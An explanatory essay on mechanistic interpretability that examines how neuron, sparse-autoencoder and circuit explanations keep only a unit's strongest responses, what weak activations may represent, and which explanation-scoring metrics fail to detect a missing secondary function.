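# What explanations of neural networks miss when they keep only a component's strongest function

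## What is kept and what is dropped when a component is explained?

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what a neural network does by examining the numbers and connections inside it. Researchers usually build these explanations from whatever is largest and set the rest aside. They focus on the inputs that activate some part of the network most strongly, the patterns behind most of the variation in its internal state, and the connections whose removal does the most damage on average. Much of the rest may be noise, but some of it may matter only on rare inputs, or on adversarial inputs, which someone has designed to make the network fail. It is hard to tell which, because most measures of a good explanation are averages, which can look excellent even when the explanation is badly wrong in a few rare cases.

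### The parts of a network and the tools for studying them

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers from the numbers in the previous layer. In a language model, the final output is a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Each entry in an inner layer's list is a neuron, and its value on a given input is its activation. A typical neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight learned in training, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

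A unit is any single number inside the network that someone tries to explain. It can be a neuron, a channel or a direction. In an image network, a channel is the set of neurons that apply one filter at every position in the picture. If a layer's numbers are treated as the coordinates of a point in space, a direction is a fixed weighting of those coordinates, and its activation is the weighted sum.

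Directions matter because researchers usually assume that they correspond to features, the properties of the input that a network represents. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites a result about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a language model. Subtracting the embedding for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to the embedding for "queen", which suggests that there is one direction for gender and another for royalty.

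Single neurons are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes one that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store many extra features if it can tolerate some overlap between them. The overlap causes interference, where one feature distorts the reading of another.

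Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, the network arranged the five directions as a pentagon, 72 degrees apart. If one feature is present at strength 1 and the other four are absent, a reading along either neighboring direction still gives about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees), and a reading along either of the two farther directions gives about −0.81. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and a small threshold removes the 0.31s. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cautions that such superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can arise without it.

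A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate model that researchers train to undo this packing. It takes the list of a layer's activations, h, and rebuilds it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. On the words "the Paris metro" it might use one direction for French places, one for public transport and a handful of others. In the standard version, training minimizes the squared distance between h and the rebuilt list, ĥ, plus a penalty on the total strength of the directions, which keeps most of them at zero.

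A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, carries out one task. It describes how the network gets from one step to the next, whereas an SAE describes what a layer represents at one moment. The idea goes back to *Zoom In* (2020), which argued that meaningful algorithms can be found in the weights between neurons. A standard example is the circuit that continues repeated text, so that after A B C A B the network predicts C. It uses two attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the text. The first head adds to each token a record of the token before it. The second finds the token whose record matches the current token, B, and that token is C.

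Researchers test such claims by intervening on the network. Ablation removes a component's contribution or replaces it with a neutral or unrelated value. If ablating the second head stops the network from predicting C, the network needed that head. Activation patching copies part of the internal state from one input's run into another's. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of copying activations from "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" and checking whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. The paper notes that this test detects only what differs between the two prompts, so it would miss a component that encodes "the answer is a city". The faithfulness of an explanation, circuit or simplified model is how closely it matches the full network.

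### Where explanations cut

The most common way to explain a unit is to run a large dataset through the network, sort the inputs by the unit's activation, and look for what the top ones, called its top-activating examples, have in common. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes one such procedure, which stores a unit's 1,000 highest activations and bases the description on 15 inputs drawn from them at random. If the unit was active on a million tokens, the other 999,000 could not be selected.

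Some methods include weaker activations but still omit a middle range. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) treats a sound clip as a positive example for a neuron if it produces at least 60 percent of the neuron's maximum activation, and as a negative example if it produces 20 percent or less. Clips in between fall into neither group, and a clip that produces 15 percent of the maximum is treated the same as one that produces no activation.

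This process identifies the unit's dominant function, what it appears to do where it responds most. Anything else it does, more weakly or on fewer inputs, is a secondary function. The vocabulary also emphasizes strong functions. For example, Barez and colleagues' formal definition of a polysemantic neuron requires large activations for each of two concepts, so a neuron with one strong function and one weak one would not qualify.

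SAEs cut in a different place. Whatever part of h the SAE fails to rebuild is the reconstruction error, h − ĥ. Researchers usually report its size as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = average of ‖h − ĥ‖² ÷ average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the mean activation over the dataset. An FVU of 0.1 means that the SAE accounts for 90 percent of the variance. Part of the loss is deliberate. The "top-k" variety of SAE keeps only the k strongest responses on each input and sets all the others to zero, with k commonly between 32 and 150. Researchers who trace circuits through SAEs sometimes put the error back in as an extra "error node". This restores the arithmetic, but as Sharkey and colleagues note, the node then holds "everything else", and nobody has explained it.

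When researchers reduce a network to a circuit, they drop connections. One automatic method, ACDC, works backward from the output. It replaces the signal along each connection with the signal from an altered input, measures how much the network's performance on the task changes, and deletes the connection if the change is below a chosen threshold. To find a circuit for a whole task, researchers average these scores over many prompts, which reduces the noise from individual examples but can also hide a connection's rare uses. For example, a connection that shifts the score by 5 on one prompt in a thousand, and by nothing on the rest, has an average effect of 0.005, so a threshold of 0.01 would remove it.

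### Four meanings of "weak"

It is tempting to say that all three methods drop "the weak part". The word covers at least four different quantities:

- Low activation: on a particular input, the unit's value is small compared with its own maximum.
- Small share of variance: across many inputs, the feature accounts for little of the spread in the layer's activations. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) measures this as the R² of a linear regression that predicts the activations from the feature's value.
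- Small weight: the connection multiplies whatever passes along it by a number near zero.
- Small average effect on the output: removing the component changes the network's predictions little, averaged over a dataset.

Different measures of a unit's strength can disagree widely. An invented unit takes the value 8 on 10 inputs out of 100,000 and zero on the rest, and it feeds one of the network's output scores through a weight of 1.25. It adds 10 to the score on those ten inputs, but its average effect is only 0.001. Its variance is about 0.0064, compared with 1 for a unit that flips between 0 and 2 with equal probability. A researcher who reads top-activating examples would find the invented unit's function at once, but one who ranks units by variance or average effect would probably discard it. A weak response can also have a large effect. For example, a response of 0.2, far below a unit's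 maximum, adds 4 to a score if the weight is 20.

Real networks show similar gaps. *Representation biases* (2025) reports on a model that computes two features with the same role in its output. The easier feature explains over 50 percent of the variance, and the harder one around 5 percent. Conversely, a large weight can have very little effect on a model's predictions. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* traces one such weight, which favors a continuation that never occurs in the training data.

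That last work also splits the fourth meaning in two. A weight's "effectiveness" is how much it changes the predictions, in either direction. Its "helpfulness" is how much removing it increases the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. A weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so a helpfulness near zero can mean either that the weight does nothing or that its help and harm roughly cancel.

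### Why researchers cut anyway

An explanation that dropped nothing would be a copy of the network. An SAE can always reduce its error by using a bigger dictionary, but Sharkey and colleagues observe that in the limit it would assign one direction to each data point, which explains nothing. Likewise, the complete network is a perfectly faithful circuit for every task it performs. Readers also have limited patience for examples, and it is not clear that reading more would help. *Circuit Insights* cites earlier work suggesting that using more than five to ten top examples improves descriptions very little.

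Limited compute also encourages researchers to keep only a component's strongest function. An intervention typically needs its own run of the network, and ACDC needs one for every connection it tests. An SAE usually has more parameters than the layer it describes.

The most serious argument for dropping a component's weaker responses is that they are noise, in which case nothing is lost. In the pentagon, the reading of 0.31 on a neighboring direction is a side effect of a different feature at full strength, not weak evidence of the neighboring feature. The threshold removes it before anything later in the network can use it, so an explanation that listed it as a secondary function would be less accurate than one that ignored it.

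*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states that superposition works only if errors are too small to damage the network's objective. In training, that objective is an average over the training data. Interference that spoils one input in a million barely affects the average, so training puts little pressure on the network to remove it. The same text calls rare features "natural candidates" for superposition. So the theory that explains why most weak readings are noise also predicts that rare features will sit in the directions that overlap most. It supports dropping most of the weak readings, but it gives no way to identify the few that might matter.

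### What an average can hide

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. An event with probability 1/e, about 37 percent, carries one nat of information, or roughly 1.44 bits. A language model's loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave the token that came next, so the loss is in nats. If a simplified model's loss on a token differs from the full network's by one nat, their probabilities for that token differ by a factor of about 2.7. A difference of 10 nats is a factor of about 22,000, so if the full network gives the right token a probability of 90 percent, a simplified model whose loss is 10 nats higher gives it about 0.004 percent.

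Now take an explanation that matches the network exactly on 99,990 of 100,000 inputs and is wrong by 10 nats on the other 10. Its average error is

(99,990 × 0 + 10 × 10) ÷ 100,000 = 0.001 nats.

That is a very good score. The tiny-language-model study treats a rise in loss of 0.01 nats, ten times as much, as small when it comes from removing 70 percent of a model's connections. But the average doesn't distinguish the first explanation from a second one that is off by 0.001 nats on every input. The second explanation's probabilities would be wrong by a tenth of a percent, which hardly anyone would care about.

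Ordinary testing would not help much either, because a random sample of 1,000 of those inputs has about a 90 percent chance of containing none of the ten. But an attacker who finds what the ten have in common can produce as many similar inputs as they like, and the average error on those inputs is 10 nats.

None of this is evidence that real networks behave this way. A low average error is equally consistent with tiny, harmless errors on every input. Telling the two cases apart requires measuring the error on individual inputs, particularly those where it is largest.

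### Three claims to keep apart

Suppose a researcher shows that the dropped part is "not just noise". That could mean any of three things.

The dropped part may carry information. The usual evidence for this is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the input from the dropped part. Barez and colleagues stress that the network itself may not use information that a probe can read out. A probe that works on an SAE's reconstruction error therefore doesn't show whether any later layer uses the information it found.

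Saying that an explanation misses something could mean that the part it drops affects the network's ordinary behavior. Testing this requires removing that part and measuring how much the output changes over typical inputs. Interference can also change the output, because the network doesn't filter all of it out and the remainder makes predictions slightly worse in general.

Or it could mean that the dropped part decides what the network does on certain rare or adversarial inputs. This claim matters most for safety, and it needs separate evidence from particular inputs on which the output changes when someone removes the dropped part and changes back when they restore it. It also needs a control, because any large enough disturbance can change an output. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing an ablation with the ablation of random components of the same size, and the same precaution applies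 to the dropped part.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next. An SAE's error might raise the loss slightly on every token without determining the outcome on any of them. In the averaging example, by contrast, the effect doesn't show up in ordinary behavior but determines the outcome on the ten inputs where it occurs. Barez and colleagues suggest that components outside a circuit may handle edge cases, but say it remains unclear how much information such simplified accounts discard or how much the omission matters.

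## What do a unit's weaker responses stand for?

Most inputs that activate a unit do so less strongly than its top-activating examples. These weaker inputs could fit the label that the top examples suggest, follow a different pattern or follow none. Studies of image classifiers and language models have generally found that labels fit less well as activation falls. It is harder to show that the rest of the network uses the weaker responses.

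### Labels that fit only the top

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) ranked sentences by how strongly they activated single neurons in the final layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and reported events such as an air battle in 1940, while those from novels described people pulling out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. Each dataset suggested a clear label for the neuron, but the three labels were unrelated.

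Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating for a neuron or random. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the top-activating sets and 14 percent of the random sets. Across four datasets, the neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect mostly to geometry. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and similar sentences sit close together within a region. The sentences that lie farthest along any direction are therefore likely to resemble one another. This would explain why random directions produced patterns 82 percent of the time, about as often as neurons did. So a clear pattern, whether among the top examples or lower in the range, is weak evidence that the unit has the function the pattern suggests.

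The choice of dataset also determines which part of a neuron's activation range a researcher sees. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten activations from pairs of datasets, the ranges overlapped only 38 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, every top sentence from one dataset activated the neuron less than every top sentence from the other. If a researcher had pooled two such datasets, the top ten would all have come from one of them, and the other's pattern would have appeared only among the weaker responses.

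Image networks show the drift more directly. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels neurons automatically using CLIP, a model that scores how well a piece of text matches an image. The method scores every image in a collection against 20,000 common English words, records the neuron's activation on each image, and picks the word that best matches the images with high activation. The version that worked best uses only the 100 images that activate the neuron most.

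They then looked at weaker responses from the neurons with the clearest labels, sampling images from the top 0.1, 1 and 5 percent. The labels fitted the top 0.1 percent quite well. In the wider samples, many images showed things only slightly related to the label, although color labels fitted better than object labels.

Some of this drift is unavoidable, because an image collection may contain few pictures of any one object. For example, the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image classifiers, has 50,000 images, 50 for each of 1,000 classes. Even if a neuron detected one class perfectly, only the top 0.1 percent of images could belong to that class. The label is therefore a poor guide to the other 2,450 images in the top 5 percent, but the drift doesn't prove that these neurons have second functions.

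### A separate label for each range

One remedy is to label the lower ranges as well. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, extended an older method that describes a neuron by a logical formula, such as "building OR sky". The older method considered only the top 0.5 percent of activations. The new one covers the whole range in four steps:

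1. Run the network on images in which people have marked the regions that show each concept, and collect all of the neuron's nonzero activations.
2. Divide the activations into five ranges with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby values.
3. For each range, mark the parts of each image where the neuron's activation falls inside it.
4. Search for the formula, with up to three concepts joined by AND, OR or AND NOT, whose regions best match the marked parts.

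Intersection over union measures how well the two sets of regions match. It is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If they share 100 pixels and together cover 400, the score is 0.25. The older search took more than an hour per neuron, so La Rosa and colleagues added a shortcut that estimates the best score each candidate formula could reach and skips the full check for those that cannot score highest. This cut the time to under two minutes.

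They applied the method to the last layer of a ResNet-18 image network trained to recognize scenes. In the lowest activation range, the best formula was usually a union of colors or very general concepts, such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey". The same few formulas came up for many neurons. In untrained networks, these formulas came up in every range, which suggests that the search returns them by default when activations are effectively random.

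La Rosa and colleagues also masked the activations in one range at a time and counted how often the network's prediction changed:

| Range | Neurons with a default label | Predictions changed by masking |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 93% | 9.7% |
| Second | 37% | 12.9% |
| Third | 1% | 12.3% |
| Fourth | 0% | 11.6% |
| Highest | 0% | 13.8% |

The middle column is good evidence that activations near zero carry little meaning of their own. Results from a second network, whose activations can be negative, support this. Its default labels were most common in the middle range, which contains the values around zero, and became rarer toward both extremes.

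Above the bottom of the range, the labels follow different patterns in different neurons. One neuron responds to streets throughout, in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises. Another responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. Weak activations also tend to fall on the surroundings of the object that causes strong ones. When La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons by hand, about 85 percent responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range. An earlier study that looked only at the highest activations had found 31 percent.

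That increase is partly a result of examining more concepts, since five formulas of three concepts give fifteen chances to find something unrelated, and one formula gives only three. La Rosa and colleagues also warn that judging whether concepts are related is subjective. About 15 percent of the neurons responded to related concepts at every level, so a lower range does not always add a new meaning.

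The masking results are harder to interpret. La Rosa and colleagues conclude that the full spectrum of activations affects the network's decisions, and masking the lowest range does change predictions about 70 percent as often as masking the highest. But they give no error bars and don't compare this with masking an equal number of randomly chosen activations. Masking the lowest range changes almost one prediction in ten even though its labels are mostly the ones that random activations would get, so the effect may reflect only the size of the disturbance. The test shows that the network is sensitive to weak activations, but not that it uses what they represent.

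### One explanation for the whole range

A description with up to fifteen concepts is hard to read. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, propose a weighted sum of concepts instead:

predicted activation = w₁ × P(concept 1 is in the image) + w₂ × P(concept 2 is in the image) + …

The probabilities come either from human labels or from a model similar to CLIP. A regression then finds weights that predict the neuron's activation on 70 percent of the images, with a penalty that keeps most weights at or near zero. The method builds a short explanation by adding one concept at a time, starting with those that have the largest weights. It stops at ten concepts, or sooner if another would not help enough. Because the regression uses every image in the training portion, a weak response that occurs often enough can appear in the explanation.

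Neuron 136, in a late layer of the image classifier ResNet-50, responds to snowmobiles, skis and sleds at high activations, and methods that use only the top examples give it a label about snow. At lower activations it responds mainly to dogs and similar animals. This looks like a second function, although sled dogs are often photographed in snow, so the two groups may be more closely related than their labels suggest. Neuron 140 in the same layer responds to birds throughout, with different kinds of birds at different strengths.

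Oikarinen and Weng also measured how much of a neuron's influence comes from its strongest responses. They set each neuron in ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on every image in the ImageNet validation set. On average, the 15 images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for 0.26 percent of its total impact. One popular labeling method uses only those 15. The top 100 images accounted for 1.5 percent, the top tenth for 31 percent and the top half for 77 percent.

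Individual strong responses still matter more than weak ones, but very few images produce strong ones. An image in the top 100 has about 7.6 times the impact of an average image, and an image in the bottom half has less than half the average impact.

These totals probably overstate how much of the weaker range is meaningful, because Oikarinen and Weng add up the sizes of the changes and ignore their direction. If a neuron's weak response slightly improves the prediction on one image and slightly worsens it on the next, both changes count toward its impact. Pure interference would therefore count as much as a real function that produced changes of the same size.

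The fuller explanations also leave most of the neuron's behavior unexplained. For late neurons in ResNet-50, the better version's predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations on images not used in the fitting, which corresponds to about 14 percent of the variance. The rest could be noise, concepts missing from the list, or combinations that a weighted sum cannot express.

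### Weak activations of SAE features

An SAE is supposed to separate meanings that neurons mix together, so its features should have cleaner weak activations than neurons do. In a one-layer language model that Anthropic trained for interpretability research, Arabic script makes up only 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which one SAE feature is active. That share is 98 percent when the activation is above 5, but only 25 percent when the feature is barely active.

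So at the bottom of the range, the label is wrong three times out of four. But the 25 percent of cases where it is right is about 190 times the share of Arabic script in the training data, so even the weakest activations carry a lot of information about Arabic script. When the researchers removed the feature's contribution at moderate activations, predictions of Arabic tokens still got worse, though by less than at high activations. This follows almost directly from using a one-layer model, where a feature's effect on the output scores is roughly proportional to its activation.

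Researchers disagree similarly about larger models. Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a response to that work, accepts that the feature stands for the bridge at very high activations but objects to equating a feature with its highest-activating examples. The objection matters most for circuits, since a later layer may combine weak activations from several features. In principle, features that all have harmless labels could together represent deception through their weak activations. This is a conjecture, with no supporting example so far. Ignoring every activation below half of the maximum could give cleaner labels, but it would discard the evidence needed to settle the question.

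In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested single-token features, whose meaning is unusually easy to check because each responds to one word and its close variants, such as "climbing" and "climbed". They ablated each feature by subtracting its contribution (its activation multiplied by its direction) from the model's internal state. They then measured the change in the logit of the feature's word (the score that the model turns into a probability). As a control, they ablated other features of similar strength at the same positions in the text.

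Ablating the single-token features lowered the word's logit significantly more than the controls did in 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of one model under one type of SAE. For the language model Gemma-2-2B, Cho and colleagues also divided the features into quartiles by activation strength. They compared the single-token features with the controls using a statistic that is 0 when neither consistently lowers the logit more and 1 when the single-token feature always does. It was between 0.27 and 0.43 in the lowest quartile and between 0.69 and 0.83 in the highest. Weakly activating features therefore had a real effect, but a less consistent one.

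That doesn't quite answer the question about weak responses, because the quartiles appear to rank whole features. The lowest quartile therefore contains features that are usually weak, not the weak responses of features that are usually strong. The experiment also measures only the logit of the feature's own word, so it can show that a dominant function persists at low strength but would miss a second function that affected other words. The typical effect is also small. Across all strengths, the median drop in the logit was 0.005 or less in Gemma-2-2B, which lowers the odds of the word by about half a percent at most.

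Cho and colleagues also found that 219 features in GPT-2 Small, an older language model, met their criteria for responding to a single word when they looked at the top five activating tokens, but only 164 did when they looked at the top ten. The other quarter had too many other tokens just below the top five.

### Noise, a second meaning or a weaker form of the first

There are three main ways to read these weaker responses. On the graded reading, a weak activation means less of the same thing, or something similar to it. Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, describes linear representations this way, with a larger activation meaning a more intense feature. The bird neuron and the street neuron fit this description. In BERT, some words become steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation increases. Bolukbasi and colleagues found such a trend for 23 to 30 percent of the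 neuron-word pairs they examined within a single dataset, but for only 7.4 percent in both of two datasets.

A unit's weaker responses could be interference, in which case they are noise or side effects of another feature and don't help the network. The default labels near zero support this reading. The weaker responses could also have a second meaning, with the unit doing another job at lower strength, as the dog and closet examples seem to suggest.

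Sampling inputs from the whole activation range helps test the graded reading. For example, EleutherAI, a research group, checks its explanations on examples drawn from each tenth of a feature's activation distribution. If the label still fits as the activation falls, the feature doesn't need a second one.

No amount of sampling can distinguish a second meaning from interference, because interference can be perfectly consistent. For example, a researcher could give a simple, accurate label to the inputs that cause the 0.31 readings in Elhage and colleagues' pentagon, even though the network discards those readings.

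To separate the two, a researcher has to intervene on the weak responses. Suppose a unit in the last layer of an image classifier has an activation of 6 on snow scenes and 1.5 on dogs, and adds 0.8 times its activation to the score for "snowmobile". On a photo of a husky, the classifier scores "husky" 0.5 higher than "wolf". The researcher sets the unit's activation to zero on that photo.

- If the response to dogs is interference, the unit has no useful connection to the dog classes. Setting it to zero removes an unwanted 1.2 from "snowmobile" and leaves "husky" ahead of "wolf". The prediction stays the same or gets slightly more confident.
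- If dogs are a second meaning, the unit also helps to identify them. Say it adds 0.6 times its activation to "husky" and nothing to "wolf". Setting it to zero removes 0.9 from "husky", and the network now answers "wolf".

If the unit's response were graded, the unit would be weakly active on images with a little snow or a distant snowmobile. Setting it to zero on those images would lower the correct snow-related scores less than on a full snow scene.

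The result also needs a control to check that random changes of the same size don't hurt the dog classes equally. The masking test by La Rosa and colleagues covers weak activations but lacks this control, and it counts changed predictions without identifying which classes were hurt. The experiment by Cho and colleagues has controls but measures only the dominant function. A good test of neuron 136 would combine the two approaches, using dog photos and measuring the scores for dog classes.

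The choice of photos would also matter. The invented unit adds to the same classes in the same proportions whether its activation is 1.5 or 6, so a later computation cannot determine from that value alone whether the image contains a dog or a little snow. Other units have to supply that information. On most photos of huskies, they might put "husky" 5 points above "wolf", and removing 0.9 would not change the answer. The unit's second meaning would decide the answer only on the few photos where the other units left the two classes almost tied, and an average over all dog photos could easily hide that effect.

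## Do the scores used to grade explanations notice a missing function?

A text explanation of a unit implies that the unit should be active on inputs that match the text and inactive on the rest. To score the explanation, researchers use human raters, existing labels or another model to determine which inputs match, then compare the results with the unit's real activations. If the explanation leaves out one of the unit's functions, the score may or may not fall, depending on the scoring formula and which inputs the researchers include.

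### Recall, precision and overlap

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, fitted the scoring methods of 19 earlier studies into one framework, NeuronEval. Every method compares two lists with one entry per input. The first holds the unit's activations, and the second records whether the concept in the explanation is present. The simplest scores reduce both lists to yes or no, typically by counting only the top few percent of activations as active. If A is the set of inputs where the unit is active and E is the set that match the explanation, then:

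- Recall = |A ∩ E| ÷ |A|, the share of active inputs that match the explanation.
- Precision = |A ∩ E| ÷ |E|, the share of matching inputs on which the unit is active.
- Intersection over union (IoU) = |A ∩ E| ÷ |A ∪ E|, the overlap measure described earlier, with inputs in place of image areas.

Some papers treat the unit as a detector for the concept instead, which swaps the meanings of recall and precision.

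Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the scores with a neuron that activates on pets. The dataset's six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active on the first three.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Of the three scores, only IoU ranks the correct explanation, "pet", highest. Recall gives "pet" the same score as "animal", which is too broad, and precision gives it the same score as "dog", which is too narrow.

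A missing function makes an explanation too narrow, which precision doesn't detect. Methods that generate test inputs from the explanation share this weakness. For example, *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes a test in which a language model reads an explanation of an image unit and writes seven prompts for images that should activate the unit and seven for unrelated images. If the unit responds to both dogs and cats but the explanation is only "dog", nothing in this procedure would lead the model to ask for a cat.

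### Judging only the strongest responses

In perhaps the most common human evaluation, raters look at a unit's top-activating examples and say whether the explanation fits them. The score is the fraction that fit, which is recall with A restricted to the top examples. Nobody checks whether other inputs that match the explanation also activate the unit, so a broad explanation like "animal" would get a perfect score.

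Recall fell for "dog" in the table, but it can only catch a missing function that appears among the inputs counted as active. Suppose the pets neuron has an activation of 6 on dogs, 1.5 on cats and zero on the other animals, and the researchers count only the top third of inputs, the two dogs, as active. "Dog" now scores 1 on all three measures, while the IoU of "pet" falls to 0.67 because the cat counts as a mistake.

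Pearson correlation avoids the cutoff by using the activations themselves. It is 1 when the activation is an increasing linear function of the prediction, and 0 when the two have no linear relationship. In this example, it is 0.98 for "dog" and only 0.83 for "pet", because "pet" predicts the same activation for cats as for dogs. An explanation that gives dogs a weight of 6 and cats a weight of 1.5 would score 1. So even a sound score can be higher for an explanation that leaves out a weak function than for one that gives it the same weight as the strong function.

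### Simulation scoring

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced the best-known automatic score in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They used GPT-4 to write an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Given only the explanation and some text, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

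Many neurons activate so rarely that a random sample of text says little about them, and a polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation. Atkinson and Feucht explain that the OpenAI team therefore also reported scores on a mixture of top-activating and random passages, to test the method as if polysemanticity had already been solved. The mixed score was never meant to cover secondary functions. In its summary, OpenAI reports that over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, and claims only that these explanations account for most of the neurons' "top-activating behavior".

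In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues audited 300 of these high-scoring explanations. To measure precision, they had a language model write sentences containing words that matched each explanation. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for anything that activated the neuron. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50, so the explanations missed about half of what activated their neurons. For example, the neuron explained as "days of the week" was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Among these 300 explanations, a higher simulation score didn't predict a better audit result.

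Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, so some of the missed half may be interference or noise. But the audit shows that a simulation score of 0.8 is little evidence that an explanation covers the weaker responses.

They blame the sample used for each score, which had ten passages, five top-activating and five random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in 10,000 contains "2001", there is about a 0.05 percent chance that any of the five random passages does. The explanation will almost certainly get a perfect score, although half of what it covers is wrong. A missing function can go undetected in the same way if it is too rare to appear in the random passages and too weak to reach the top five.

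### Two sanity checks

Oikarinen and colleagues propose two tests that any score should pass. Both start from the list of inputs that match a correct explanation:

1. The missing labels test deletes about half of the matches at random, which makes the explanation too narrow.
2. The extra labels test adds about as many false matches as there are true ones, which makes it too broad.

A good score should fall in both cases. Oikarinen and colleagues counted a score as passing if it fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90 percent of neurons. They required this both for real neurons in image and language models and for idealized neurons that match their concept perfectly.

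The results depend heavily on how rare the concept is. Suppose a unit is active on 10 inputs out of 10,000, and a perfect explanation matches exactly those ten. All the scores below start at 1:

| Score | After losing 5 of the 10 matches | After gaining 10 false matches |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 |
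| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Accuracy is the share of all inputs that the explanation gets right. It barely changes because 9,990 inputs neither activate the unit nor match the original explanation. AUC is the chance that the explanation ranks a random active input above a random inactive one, with ties counting half. Ten false matches have little effect on AUC because they are a small share of the 9,990 inactive inputs.

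Of the 18 scores that Oikarinen and colleagues tested, five passed: correlation, IoU, cosine similarity (correlation without first subtracting the averages), the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and AUPRC (which summarizes precision and recall over all cutoffs). Recall and AUC failed the extra labels test, precision failed the missing labels test, and accuracy failed both.

Correlation also failed when calculated on a mixture of top and random inputs. With 25 inputs from the top 0.2 percent and 25 random ones, the score fell for only 60 percent of real neurons in the extra labels test, compared with 99.9 percent under uniform sampling. Most of the false matches are on inputs where the neuron is inactive, and 25 random inputs seldom include a false match.

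They also scored correct and incorrect explanations for neurons whose function is known, such as those in a classifier's final layer, and measured how reliably each score ranked the correct ones first, with 1 being perfect. Correlation did best, at 0.88, while the version with top and random inputs got 0.66.

Oikarinen and colleagues say that passing is necessary but not sufficient. The test is easier than detecting a real missing function, because it deletes half of the matches, spread over strong and weak activations alike, while a real secondary function might account for one match in a thousand, all of them weak. Recall does well on the missing labels test, but it still did not detect the cats once the cutoff excluded them.

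### Human ratings beyond the top examples

Correlation is expensive to compute when human raters label the images, because they have to check every image for the concept. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that labeling 50,000 images costs about $600 for one explanation of one neuron. A small random sample is cheaper but may include no images that contain the concept.

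They used importance sampling, which draws the most informative inputs more often and then corrects for the uneven sampling. Correlation is the average, over all images, of the neuron's activation multiplied by the presence of the concept, after both are standardized (by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation). Sampling is most efficient when each image's chance of being drawn is proportional to the size of that product. Which images contain the concept isn't known in advance, so they estimated this with SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. They drew one image in five uniformly at random, without using the estimate. To correct the result, they weighted each image by its probability under uniform sampling divided by its actual probability, so an image that was ten times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling counts a tenth as much.

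The second problem is that raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, gave the wrong answer about 23 percent of the time. Suppose a concept is present in 5 percent of images, and two out of three raters say they see it in a particular image. A majority vote counts the concept as present, but by Bayes' rule the probability that it is present is only about 15 percent. *Beyond Top Activations* uses this probability instead of the vote.

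Importance sampling cut the number of images needed about 13-fold, and the better treatment of ratings cut the number of ratings per image about threefold. Together they reduced the cost of a study of 1,000 explanations from about $90,000 to $2,160.

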